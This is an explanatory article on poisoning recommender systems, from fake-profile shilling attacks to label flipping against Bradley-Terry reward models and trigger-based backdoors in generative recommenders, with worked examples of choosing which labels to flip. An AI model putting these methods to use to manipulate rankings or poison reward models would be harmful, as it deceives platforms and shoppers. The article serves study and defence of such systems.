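# Poisoning attacks on recommendation systems that learn from textual preference data

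## What is a recommender that learns from text, and what does poisoning it mean?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks items such as products, films or posts by how much it predicts a user will like them. Online shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks depend on recommenders. Older designs learned what people like from star ratings and clicks alone. Many newer ones also learn from text, including customers' reviews and sellers' product descriptions. Textual preference data is text that expresses or accompanies a judgement of how much someone likes an item, such as a review with its star rating.

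Much of this data comes from people the platform does not know. Anyone with an account can post a review, and sellers write their own product pages. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker who poisons a recommender usually wants to move a chosen item up or down its recommendation list.

### From a review to a ranking

Suppose a customer buys a kettle, gives it four stars, and comments, "Boils fast, but the lid sticks." The platform stores the rating and comment along with the customer and product they belong to. A program called a text encoder then turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together, so a complaint about another kettle's stiff lid should have a nearby embedding even if it uses different words.

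What happens next depends on the design, but the arithmetic is simple in outline. Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Review-based Recommender Systems*, a survey of the field, start from a recommender that ignores text. It gives every user a list of numbers p and every item a list q, and predicts the user's rating of the item as p·q + b. The dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results", and b is a constant. A recommender that reads reviews builds two further lists from text: s from the reviews the user has written, and t from the reviews the item has received. It can predict from these alone, as s·t + b, or join them to the older lists, which works out as

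predicted rating = p·q + s·t + b

During training, the computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the ratings people gave. It uses the kettle review's four stars as a rating to match and the review's words to help form t. Because the text term is added to the total, a change in t can raise or lower the kettle's predicted rating even if p and q don't change.

When a shopper opens the site, the recommender scores each candidate item, sorts the items and shows the top few. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this top-k recommendation, where k is the length of the list. An item just below the cut does not appear, so a small change in its score can decide whether anyone sees it.

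Platforms use reviews as well as ratings largely because ratings are scarce. Most users rate very few items, and a new product may have only a handful of ratings. Hasan and colleagues cite work showing that review text helps fill this gap and improves accuracy. The same scarcity probably helps an attacker, since one more review matters a lot when a product has only three.

### Three kinds of recommender, and which are in use

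Collaborative filtering learns only from who rated or clicked what. It assumes that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. The model represents the kettle as an identification number with a learned list of numbers attached, and it receives no review text.

Recommenders that learn from text work the same way but also use embeddings of reviews, titles or descriptions. Some platforms use a large language model to produce the embeddings or summarize a user's tastes, while a conventional model still ranks the items. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call such systems "LLM-enhanced" in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*.

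In a recommender built on a language model, the language model itself generates the recommendation. The platform gives it the user's history, often with the candidate items, written as text or as special codes. For example, a prompt in *AgentRecBench* (2025), a research benchmark, contains a user's past review texts and star ratings, a list of items, and an instruction to rank the items by how well each matches the user's preference.

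All three kinds now run on live platforms. Identification numbers still dominate. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and YouTube, notes that industrial recommenders rely on massive tables of learned numbers, indexed by item and similar categories. Amazon's bookstore uses collaborative filtering, according to researchers writing in Tech Policy Press. Many companies are now adding text to models of this older type. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added features that a language model had written about each user's tastes to a production model trained on past engagement and item attributes. AUC-ROC, a standard measure of ranking quality, rose by 4.4%.

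Other deployments depend more heavily on text. Hu, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *From Sessions to Serving*, describe the recommender on the website of the software company Autodesk. It represents each item by an embedding of its title, description and some metadata such as content type, and ranks items by how closely their embeddings align with the user's. The engineers could also use a learned identity for each item, but they switched it off in production because the text was rich enough without it. On a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users, *L2Rec* (2026) fed language-model embeddings of users and items into the existing pipeline for a month, and click-through rose by 9.24%. *From Unstructured to Structured* (2026) reports that a large e-commerce service extracts attributes from product text and uses them to train its product embedding model, so the seller's wording feeds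 into training itself.

YouTube has a recommender built on a language model in production. He et al. trained an existing language model further on a mixture that was half watch histories and half video information, including titles, descriptions and captions. The model generates short codes that stand for the videos it recommends. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested a generative system, OneRec, on its main feeds, which have 400 million daily users, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). *PIT* (2026) used its successor, OneRec-V2, as the production baseline. OneRec also generates video codes, so it resembles a language model more in how it is built than in its input data.

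Amazon's shopping assistant is the clearest example of a language model that uses customer reviews. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon trained the assistant, then called Rufus, on its entire product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and information from the web. Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 and says it gives personalised product suggestions.

This last kind is often too slow to use in full. *MixLM* (2025) looked at earlier industrial systems and found that most had to replace the language model with a smaller, simpler one, or drop some text features, to answer quickly enough. These examples are companies' accounts of their own systems. They show that each kind exists at scale, but not how common each is. Most of the text these systems use is titles and descriptions, and only the Amazon assistant clearly trains on customer reviews. This matters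 when judging the attack research, much of which assumes a model trained on reviews.

### From ratings to comparisons

Some recommenders learn from pairwise comparisons instead of predicting star ratings. A pairwise comparison is a training record of which of two options someone preferred. Few shoppers provide such records, so researchers often create them from ratings.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, did this with Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products. They paired customer comments and recorded the comment that came with the higher rating as the winner of each pair. If the kettle comment above came with four stars and "Stopped working after a week" came with one, the kettle comment would win. They computed the embeddings with BERT, a language model widely used as a text encoder.

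Because the comparisons are converted from ratings, the two comments in a pair may come from different people with different standards, neither of whom compared anything. The scores apply to comments, so a shop would still need a way to turn them into product rankings. One rating can also affect several records if the same comment appears in several pairs. Wu and colleagues justify the conversion by citing earlier work in which comparisons gave better recommendations than ratings alone.

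A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a model that gives each option a single number, fitted so that preferred options score higher. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Writing R(x) for the score of option x, and exp for the exponential function,

P(y preferred to x) = exp(R(y)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(x))))

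The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference. If one comment scores 2.0 and another scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring comment is about 1 / 1.33, or 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because the differences would stay the same.

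Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice the computer minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability summed over all the records:

loss = −Σ [ (1 − o) log P(x preferred to y) + o log P(y preferred to x) ]

Here o is the preference label in the record, which is 0 if x won, 1 if y won and 0.5 for a tie. For the earlier pair, whose scores differ by 1.1, a label that agrees with the scores adds −log 0.75, or about 0.29, to the loss, while a reversed label adds −log 0.25, or about 1.39. Training can reduce this larger loss only by narrowing the gap between the two scores or reversing their order, which is what an attacker who reverses labels wants.

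The same mathematics is used outside this experiment. Hou and colleagues list Bayesian Personalized Ranking among the standard losses for recommenders. It takes an item the user chose and one the user did not, and applies the logistic function to the difference between their scores. These scores are specific to each user, whereas Wu and colleagues fit one set of scores for everybody. Chatbot developers also fit Bradley–Terry reward models as a step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

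### What an attacker can change

A promotion attack tries to raise the rank of a chosen target, and a demotion attack tries to lower it. A kettle maker might promote its own model or demote a competitor's. An attacker can do either in four ways, only some of which change the training data.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Does it alter training? | Does it alter what a trained model reads? |
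|---|---|---|---|
| A label | Reversing the record of which comment won | Yes | No |
| A set of user profiles | Creating fifty accounts that all give the kettle five stars | Yes | Not directly |
| A review | Posting an invented account of the kettle's merits | Yes, if the platform trains on reviews | Yes, if the model consults reviews when it ranks or answers |
| An item's own text | Rewording the product description | Only if the platform later trains on the new wording | Yes |

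Label flipping, the attack that Wu and colleagues study, reverses recorded preferences and leaves the texts unchanged. They reason that the answers are easier to tamper with than the texts, because the organiser of a comparison usually fixes the options in advance. An attacker might infect users' devices, open fake accounts or pay the people who supply the comparisons. Checking the answers by hand helps little, because a preference has no correct value.

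Adding invented users with invented ratings or clicks is called a fake-profile or shilling attack, and it works even on recommenders that don't use text. Fake reviews are harder to classify. If a platform trains on reviews, a fake one is poisoning in the strict sense. But Amazon says its assistant answers shoppers' questions using listing details, customer reviews and community answers, so a fake review could influence an answer there without any retraining.

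Changing an item's description is usually a test-time text edit, meaning that it changes text an already trained model reads but doesn't change the model's training. Such an edit can work in the Autodesk design because the system computes each item's embedding ahead of time from its title and description, so a reworded description would change the item's embedding as soon as the system recomputed it. Wang and colleagues accordingly distinguish these "textual attacks" from data poisoning. The distinction is less clear where a platform keeps training on new product text, because an edit made to fool today's model may become training data for the next one.

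The attack budget is the share of the training data that the attacker changes or adds. Wu and colleagues trained on 4,500 comparisons in their Amazon experiment, so a budget of 1% means 45 reversed labels. Budgets are hard to compare across different attacks, because one fake account can contribute many ratings and writing a review takes more effort than flipping a label.

The attacker's other resource is knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings and a black-box attacker does not, but Wu and colleagues apply this distinction separately to the model and the data. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the model knows its architecture, or how the network is put together. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the data sees the whole training set, while a black-box attacker can see and alter only part of it. An outsider attacking a real shop could probably read the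 public reviews but not the click records or the model's design.

Papers in this field usually report an attack success rate. The term's meaning varies between papers and even within the one by Wu and colleagues, where it sometimes means how often the target outscores the alternatives and sometimes how often a chatbot trained on the poisoned scores gives the response the attacker wanted.

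## How were recommenders attacked before they learned from text?

Researchers began publishing attacks on recommenders in the early 2000s, when the usual training data was a table of star ratings. An outsider could change that table only by opening accounts and rating items, so the attacks relied on fake profiles. Researchers were still building on these attacks in October 2026.

Each fake profile gives a target item the highest possible rating to promote it or the lowest to demote it. Early papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks. The profile also rates other products, known as filler items, to resemble those of real customers. Without these ratings, a recommender that relies on similarity between users would have no basis for using the profile's rating of the target.

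### How a few invented users change a prediction

A user-based neighbour method predicts what a shopper will think of a kettle by finding the people whose past ratings best match the shopper's and combining their opinions of it. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked a tuned version of this method, which uses the formula

predicted rating = shopper's average + Σ w × (neighbour's rating of the item − neighbour's average) / Σ w

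Here w is the similarity between the shopper and a neighbour, measured by correlation. It is 1 when their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Subtracting averages accounts for some people rating more generously than others.

Suppose a small shop has four real customers, and the recommender uses the two nearest neighbours who have rated the kettle. An attacker adds two fake accounts:

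| Account | Toaster | Blender | Lamp | Fan | Kettle | Similarity to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −0.22 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

Before the attack, Dana's nearest neighbours are Carla and Ben. Carla rated the kettle 0.8 below her own average and Ben rated it 1.6 below his. The average of these differences, weighted by similarity, is about 1.2 below. Dana's average is 3, so her predicted rating is about 1.8 stars. After the attack, the two fakes are her nearest neighbours. They gave the kettle 5, which is 1.6 above their average of 3.4, so the prediction rises to 4.6.

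The attacker didn't need to see Dana's ratings. Each filler rating in the fake accounts is the average of the four real customers' ratings for that product. This is called an average attack, and it works because an account with average ratings resembles many real customers. Many sites publish average ratings, so an attacker can often look them up.

A random attack needs even less information, because the attacker draws every filler rating from around the site's overall average. The fake profiles therefore resemble any given shopper's only by chance. The bandwagon attack, which Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) describe in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, adds top ratings for a few best-sellers. Most customers have rated some best-sellers, so the fake profiles overlap with nearly every customer's. An attacker can find out which items are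 popular without access to the site's data.

### What the early experiments found

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, equal to 0.3% to 1.3% of the number of real users, and tried to promote or demote 22 films. To measure exposure, they counted how many of the 22 appeared in a user's top 40, because half of all recommendation searches on the site ended within the first 40 films.

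Before the attack, the average was 0.57 films per user. A hundred fakes using the average attack raised it by 1,918%, to about 11.5 of the 22 films. Even 25 fakes with random fillers raised it to about 4.6. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, which is a problem for any shop with new products. The attacks increased the recommender's average error by at most 0.023 of a star, so an operator watching only that figure could easily miss them.

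Each fake user rated every film in the catalogue, which Lam and Riedl acknowledged an operator could easily spot. But *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) later reported that an average attack can succeed with a small set of filler items, and that the bandwagon attack is nearly as effective.

The choice of algorithm mattered more. An item-based neighbour method compares products instead of people. It predicts Dana's rating of the kettle from Dana's ratings of products that customers rated similarly to the kettle. An attacker can add whole rows to the ratings table but only a few entries to each product's column, where most ratings come from real customers. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, even after the strongest promotion attack on this method, the average top 40 contained fewer than one target film. Some demotion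 attacks backfired, including one with a hundred fake customers and random filler ratings that made the targets appear over four times as often as before.

Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to get around this resistance. The attacker picks products that a particular group of customers likes, gives them and the target the highest rating, and gives everything else the lowest. In the small shop, the fake profiles would rate the toaster, lamp and kettle 5 and the blender and fan 1. The kettle's column would then look more like the columns for the toaster and lamp, which Dana likes.

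Williams and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens set of 943 users. They tried to promote films to people who had given high ratings to well-known horror films such as *Alien* and *Psycho*. About ten fake profiles, or 1% of the number of users, raised the item-based predictions for this group by 0.6 stars. The average effect on all users was unremarkable. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, Mobasher and colleagues (2007) later concluded that user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to certain attacks.

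The blogger Greg Linden, discussing that paper in *Attacking recommender systems* (2007), argued that spam in a personalised recommender reaches only users whose tastes are close to the fake profiles, while spam on a site-wide list of popular items reaches everybody. Personalisation therefore lowers the payoff for an attacker who wants a mass audience. It is less of an obstacle to an attacker with a product to sell, because the segment attack reaches the people most likely to buy it.

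### Choosing the fake ratings by calculation

An average attack builds fake ratings the same way whatever algorithm the platform runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead worked out which fake ratings would best serve the attacker's goal against a given algorithm. They adapted a method that other researchers had used to poison classifiers like spam filters and other learning systems. They targeted matrix factorisation, the method that predicts ratings from the user and item lists p and q.

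The difficulty is that the platform will refit all of these lists after the fake ratings arrive. An attacker who plans against today's model is planning against one that will no longer exist. Li and colleagues therefore set up a problem with two levels:

choose fake ratings F to maximise benefit(model(F))

where model(F) = the lists p and q that best fit the real ratings and F together

At the inner level, the platform trains its model as usual, and at the outer level, the attacker chooses the fake ratings. The attacker can add a limited number of fake users, each of whom can rate a limited number of items within the normal scale. The attacker's benefit can be the predicted rating of a target item, the total disruption to everyone's predictions, or a mix of the two. One version rewards raising the target's predicted rating while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, which leaves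 less evidence.

Li and colleagues started with random fake ratings, fitted the model, and calculated how a small change in each fake rating would alter the attacker's benefit. They then moved each one slightly in the direction that increased the benefit, reset any that went outside the allowed scale to its nearest limit, refitted the model, and repeated the process.

The hard part is calculating the effect of one rating on a model that has to be refitted. At the best fit, each item's list q satisfies

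λq = Σ (r − p·q) p

where the sum covers everyone who rated the item, r is the rating each person gave, and λ is a constant that keeps the numbers small. If the attacker raises one fake rating slightly, and the users' lists stay roughly where they are, this equation gives the change in q:

change in q per extra star = (λI + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹ p_fake

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The fake rating pulls the item's list in a direction that depends on the fake user's list, p_fake. Each person who has rated the item adds to the sum inside the brackets, and because the formula inverts that sum, more ratings make the pull weaker. This fits the results of Lam and Riedl, who attacked a different algorithm and found that films with few ratings were the easiest to promote.

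In tests on MovieLens, fake users with calculated ratings helped the attacker more than fake users with random ratings. But the fake users had rated films picked at random, while real people favour popular ones, so a standard statistical test could tell them apart. Li and colleagues then tried a second version that balanced the attacker's benefit against keeping the ratings close to normal patterns. It was slightly less effective, but the test no longer showed a clear difference between fake and real users.

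These experiments measured prediction errors and the target's average predicted rating, so they don't show how many more people would have seen the target. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. Li and colleagues defended this assumption as a worst case, on the principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. The results therefore show what is possible in principle, but they are a poor guide to what a seller with fifty accounts could do.

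### Aiming at the recommendation list

Later researchers adapted the attack to other recommender designs and measured exposure directly. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, Yang and colleagues (2017) targeted recommenders that suggest items people often visit together, so they faked visits instead of ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) attacked graph-based recommenders, a design they report eBay and Huawei's app store had used.

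A graph-based recommender treats ratings as links between users and items. To make suggestions for Dana, it simulates a random walk that starts at Dana, moves to an item Dana has rated, then to another user who rated that item, and so on. The walk is more likely to follow links with higher ratings, and at every step it has a fixed chance of jumping back to Dana. The recommender suggests the unrated items that the walk visits most often. A fake user who rates both the lamp and the kettle creates a new route to the kettle for everyone who has rated the lamp.

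Fang and colleagues wanted to maximise the hit ratio, the fraction of normal users whose list includes the target. Solving this exactly is impractical, partly because ratings must be whole numbers. They replaced the hit ratio with a smoother quantity calculated from the walk, allowed fractional ratings during the search, and then converted the result to whole numbers.

The attack raised an unpopular item's hit ratio about 580-fold when each user received ten recommendations and fake users equaled 1% of normal users. Because a hit ratio can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 0.2%. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues' attack left an unpopular item with a hit ratio of 0.0%, while the new attack reached 0.4%. On a service with ten million users, 0.4% would still be 40,000 people, which could matter a great deal to a small seller while hardly affecting the average customer.

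The attack also needed less inside knowledge than Li and colleagues had assumed. It still promoted the target item when the attacker didn't know how often the walk jumped back to its start. Fake users designed against a graph-based recommender also worked to some extent on one that used matrix factorisation.

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, returned to matrix factorisation, this time to get the target item into people's recommendation lists. Their method estimates which real users most influence whether the item is recommended, and uses those estimates to design the attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) went back to the older neighbour methods and also treated attacks on them as an optimisation problem. PoisonRec, a 2020 system cited in the survey *Poisoning Attacks against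 Recommender Systems* (2024), worked without knowledge of the recommender's algorithm and adjusted its fake behaviour according to the recommender's responses.

Many current recommenders predict the next item from the order of a user's recent clicks or purchases. A fake profile for these recommenders is an invented history in which the order of items matters. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested such histories on recommenders that generate item codes, as Kuaishou's OneRec does. Fake histories made up 1% of the training set. Some contained random items followed by the target. In others, a popular item, the trigger, came just before the target.

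On Amazon data for industrial products, the plain histories raised the target's appearance in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points, while the histories with a trigger raised it by 43.3 points. The gain was 33.5 points for office products and 9.8 for short videos. These figures count only users whose latest item was the trigger, so they can't be compared with Fang and colleagues' 0.4% of all users. The attack with a trigger creates a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A seller could use one to have a product suggested right after a best-seller, and the platform might not notice because other users' recommendations would change little.

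### Why the words did not matter

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 papers on attacks. It attributes the move to optimisation partly to detection, because fixed recipes leave recognisable patterns that platforms learned to filter. The survey defines poisoning in general as the two-level problem, and allows the attacker to develop the attack on a surrogate, or stand-in model, when the real one is inaccessible. It also covers federated recommenders, which train partly on users' devices. An attacker can poison these by sending harmful model updates from devices it controls, without inventing any ratings.

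The survey's definition lets attackers alter item features such as text and images. Attacks on collaborative filtering didn't alter these features because the recommender didn't use them. A four-star review counted the same whether it praised a kettle's speed or complained about its lid. An attacker promoting a kettle to people who wanted a quiet one couldn't reach them by describing it as quiet, and had to guess which other products they had rated.

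Early researchers knew that product information could be false. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, treated falsifying it as a separate kind of attack and compared it to stuffing web pages with misleading keywords to fool search engines. They hoped that combining ratings with item information would protect against both kinds of attack, since an attacker would have to fake both kinds of data. The 2007 study by Mobasher and colleagues gave this some support, finding that hybrid recommenders may be more robust to fake profiles. But the protection depends on item information being hard to fake, and on an open shopping site the same person may be able to supply both the information and the ratings.

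## How can a few changed preference labels raise or lower an item's rank?

An attacker can flip preference labels, without writing any text, to manipulate a recommender that learns from pairwise comparisons. Wu and colleagues devised two ways to choose which labels to flip. One calculates how much each label affects the trained model, and the other finds texts that resemble the target.

### What the attacker can do

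The attacker can change at most B of the preference labels o, but can't edit the texts or add records. The aim of a promotion attack is for the retrained model to score a target text at least as high as most alternatives. Writing θ for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and δ for the list of label changes, the attacker's problem is

choose δ to maximise P(R(target) ≥ R(x))

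where R uses the θ that minimises loss(texts, labels o + δ)

and Σ |δᵢ| ≤ B

P is the probability that the inequality holds for a text x drawn at random from the target's competitors. Each δᵢ is 0 if the attacker leaves a label unchanged, and +1 or −1 if the attacker reverses it. A demotion attack reverses the inequality. As in Li and colleagues' attack on star ratings, the attacker has to plan for a model that the platform will train later. Wu and colleagues write "arg max" for the training step, but training minimises the loss, as their own derivation of the attack assumes.

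The attacker can't compare the target with every possible text, so they count how many texts in a sample it matches or outscores. They still can't try every set of labels to change, because they would have to train a model for each one, and the number of ways to pick 45 labels out of 4,500 has more than a hundred digits.

The attacker would also like to stay unnoticed, but Wu and colleagues designed the attacks without this goal and then measured how accurately the poisoned model predicted preferences in fresh data. They argue that even a drop in accuracy of more than ten percentage points need not arouse suspicion, because people disagree about preferences anyway.

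### Why some labels are worth more than others

An invented example shows why the choice of labels matters. Suppose a shop has 4,500 comparisons of kettle reviews and fits a linear reward model, which gives each feature of a text a weight and scores the text by adding up the weights. For simplicity, the two texts in each pair differ in only one feature. In 2,000 pairs, that feature is the complaint "it leaks", and the text containing it wins 200 times. In 40 pairs, it is the rare phrase "gooseneck spout", and the text containing it wins 10 times. The remaining pairs differ in other features.

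Because only one feature differs, the gap between the two scores is that feature's weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight that best fits the data makes the predicted chance of winning equal to the observed share of wins, which gives

weight = ln(wins / losses)

The complaint's weight is ln(200/1,800), or −2.20, and the phrase's weight is ln(10/30), or −1.10. The attacker's target, "Gooseneck spout, but it leaks," has both features, so it scores −3.30. A text with neither scores 0. To match that score, the attacker has to raise one of the weights until it cancels out the other.

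| Feature the attacker works on | Pairs | Wins before | Weight needed | Wins needed | Labels to flip | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gooseneck spout" | 40 | 10 | +2.20 | 36 | 26 | 0.58% |
| "It leaks" | 2,000 | 200 | +1.10 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 28.9% |

Both routes give the target a score of 0, but one takes fifty times as many flips as the other. Mixing them doesn't help, because an attacker who stopped after 25 flips on the phrase would need another 50 on the complaint to bring the score to 0.

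How hard an attack is therefore depends on how many comparisons involve the target's features. An attacker can easily outweigh a few dozen honest judgements, but not two thousand. But the attacker needs some comparisons to work with. If no pair in the shop's data involved the phrase, only the harder route would remain.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few comparisons can change which chatbots rank highest in Bradley–Terry rankings. Chatbots with close scores were the most likely to swap places. Removing a comparison has less effect than reversing it, since a reversal takes a win from one chatbot and gives it to the other.

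The method that needs fewer label changes also raises every other text that mentions a gooseneck spout. Texts about gooseneck kettles that don't leak now score +2.20 and outrank the target. Matching a neutral text's score may also not raise the target's rank enough if many texts score above zero. The attacker could go on to flip all 30 of the phrase's losses. The phrase would then win every comparison, and its weight would grow without limit unless the training procedure limited it.

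### Choosing labels by calculation

Real texts differ in hundreds of ways at once, so an attacker can't pick the best labels to flip from a table. The gradient method of Wu and colleagues estimates the value of each flip from how much a slight change in that label would help or hurt the attacker's goal.

The original goal has no useful slope. It counts how many texts the target outscores, and a slight change in the scores usually leaves the count the same. The method therefore uses a smoother stand-in:

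U = R(target) − average of R(x) over the sampled texts

U rises whenever the target gains on the average text, which is convenient but can mislead. Suppose four competing texts score 2 and a fifth scores −10. Their average is −0.4, so a target scoring 1 is above average but beats only one of the five. An attack could also increase U by lowering the scores of a few texts that already rank below the target, which would not improve the target's rank.

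Labels pose a similar problem, because a recorded preference can only be a win, a loss or a tie. The method treats each label as if it could take any value from 0 to 1, computes the gradients, and converts the result back into whole flips at the end.

The slope of U with respect to the labels has two parts:

slope of U = (slope of R(target) − average slope of R(x)) × dθ/dδ

The part in brackets describes how the scores respond to the model's parameters, and standard software computes it easily. The last factor, dθ/dδ, describes how the trained parameters respond to the labels. No formula gives the trained parameters directly, because they come out of a long training process. But training ends at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the slope of the loss is zero. If a label changes slightly, the valley shifts, and the parameters have to move to the new bottom. The implicit function theorem,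 a standard result in calculus, turns this requirement into an equation:

dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ × d(slope of the loss)/dδ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Changing a label moves the minimum of the loss a long way in directions where the loss curves gently, but hardly at all where it curves steeply. Many comparisons involving the same feature make the loss curve more steeply in that feature's direction.

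In the kettle example, the curvature for each feature is the number of pairs multiplied by the share of wins and the share of losses, which gives 40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5 for the phrase and 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 180 for the complaint. The formula therefore predicts that one flip will raise the target's score by 1/7.5, or 0.133, if it concerns the phrase and by 1/180, or 0.0056, if it concerns the complaint, so the method would correctly choose the phrase.

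These slopes are accurate only for small changes. Dividing the gap of 3.30 by 0.133 gives about 25 flips, close to the true 26. The same division for the complaint gives 593 flips, less than half of the 1,300 needed. The calculation therefore works better for ranking labels than for predicting how many an attacker must change.

A neural network adds another complication. Its training starts from random parameters, and different starts can lead to different valleys. The attacker doesn't know which start the platform will use. Wu and colleagues therefore run the calculation on several networks with different random starts, as follows:

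1. For each network, compute the slope of U for every label, scale the slopes to a standard size, and treat them as proposed label changes.
2. Cut off any change that would take a label below 0 or above 1. A label that already favours the attacker can't move further in that direction, so its proposed change becomes zero.
3. Average the proposed changes over all the networks.
4. Flip the B labels with the largest average changes, and leave the rest alone.

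Averaging over random starting points favours labels that matter wherever training begins. Wu and colleagues compared this with starting from a network already trained on clean data. In simulated robot-control tasks, where the model learns from comparisons of robots' movements, the pre-trained version of the attack almost never succeeded. They suspect it relied too heavily on one starting point.

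An attacker who doesn't know the platform's network design either can calculate the flips on a stand-in network and hope they work on the real one. In the robot tasks, flips calculated on a network with half as many units in its middle layer worked about as well as those calculated on the real design. Hiding a reward model's design would probably give a platform little protection in such cases.

### Why text makes the calculation expensive

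The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The time needed to invert it grows with the cube, as Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Text models have many parameters because embeddings are long. The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues' network for the Amazon comments had a middle layer of 1,024 units. Connecting a 768-number embedding to a layer of that size takes 786,432 weights, and a Hessian for those weights alone would have about 620 billion entries.

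Koh and Liang avoided the inversion with methods such as conjugate gradients, which approach the answer through repeated multiplications without writing out the whole table. Wu and colleagues tried this and found it either very slow or ineffective. One attack on a video-game task took about 12 hours.

Shrinking the problem worked better. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most and describes each text by its position along them. Wu and colleagues kept 20 directions for the Amazon comments and used a stand-in network with a middle layer of 32 units. This gives 640 connections from the input to that layer, and their Hessian has about 410,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. They also tried replacing each input with a shorter embedding from a reward model trained on clean data.

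Shortening the embeddings with PCA may remove the kind of rare feature that made the kettle attack easy, because PCA keeps what varies most across all the texts, and a phrase that appears in only 40 pairs contributes little to that variation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the learned embedding. The platform will retrain on poisoned data, so its embedding may change in ways that the attacker's calculation doesn't include.

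Such effects have since become easier to compute, though only approximately. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) still describes the exact calculation as intractable for modern models. Researchers instead replace the Hessian with a simpler table of similar shape, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies one such approximation to large language models without building the full table.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter language model. They compressed the data stored for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, after which estimating the influence of the labels took seconds. They wanted to find biased labels, but an attacker needs much the same information. Computing the Hessian is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for Wu and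 colleagues, provided that the approximations are good enough to pick out the right labels.

### Flipping the comparisons nearest the target

The other method, rank-by-distance, avoids this calculation. To promote a target, the attacker measures how far the losing text in each comparison is from the target, then flips the labels of the B comparisons whose losing texts are closest. A reward model tends to give similar texts similar scores, so training it to score texts near the target higher should raise the target's score too.

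To demote a target instead, the attacker measures its distance to the winning text in each comparison and flips the labels where that distance is smallest. If there are several targets, the attacker uses the distance to the nearest one.

Wu and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

- **RBD-Norm** uses the straight-line distance between the two texts' input representations, which for the Amazon comments are BERT embeddings.
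- **RBD-Reward** uses the difference between the two texts' scores under a reward model trained on clean data.
- **RBD-Embedding** uses the straight-line distance between embeddings that such a reward model has learned internally.

RBD-Norm requires the least knowledge from an attacker. Anyone who can read the comparisons can run the texts through a public encoder, sort them by distance and flip labels. A person paid to supply preferences could follow the same rule by hand, always favouring the text that looks more like the target. This simplicity concerns Wu and colleagues because the people who answer the comparisons could themselves be attackers.

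RBD-Reward can flip the wrong labels because texts with similar scores may have little in common. In the kettle example, the target scores −3.30, a text with only the complaint scores −2.20, and a text with only the phrase scores −1.10. RBD-Reward therefore treats the complaint as closer to the target and uses its flips there. Twenty-six flips would raise the target's score by only 0.14, whereas using them on the phrase would raise it by 3.30.

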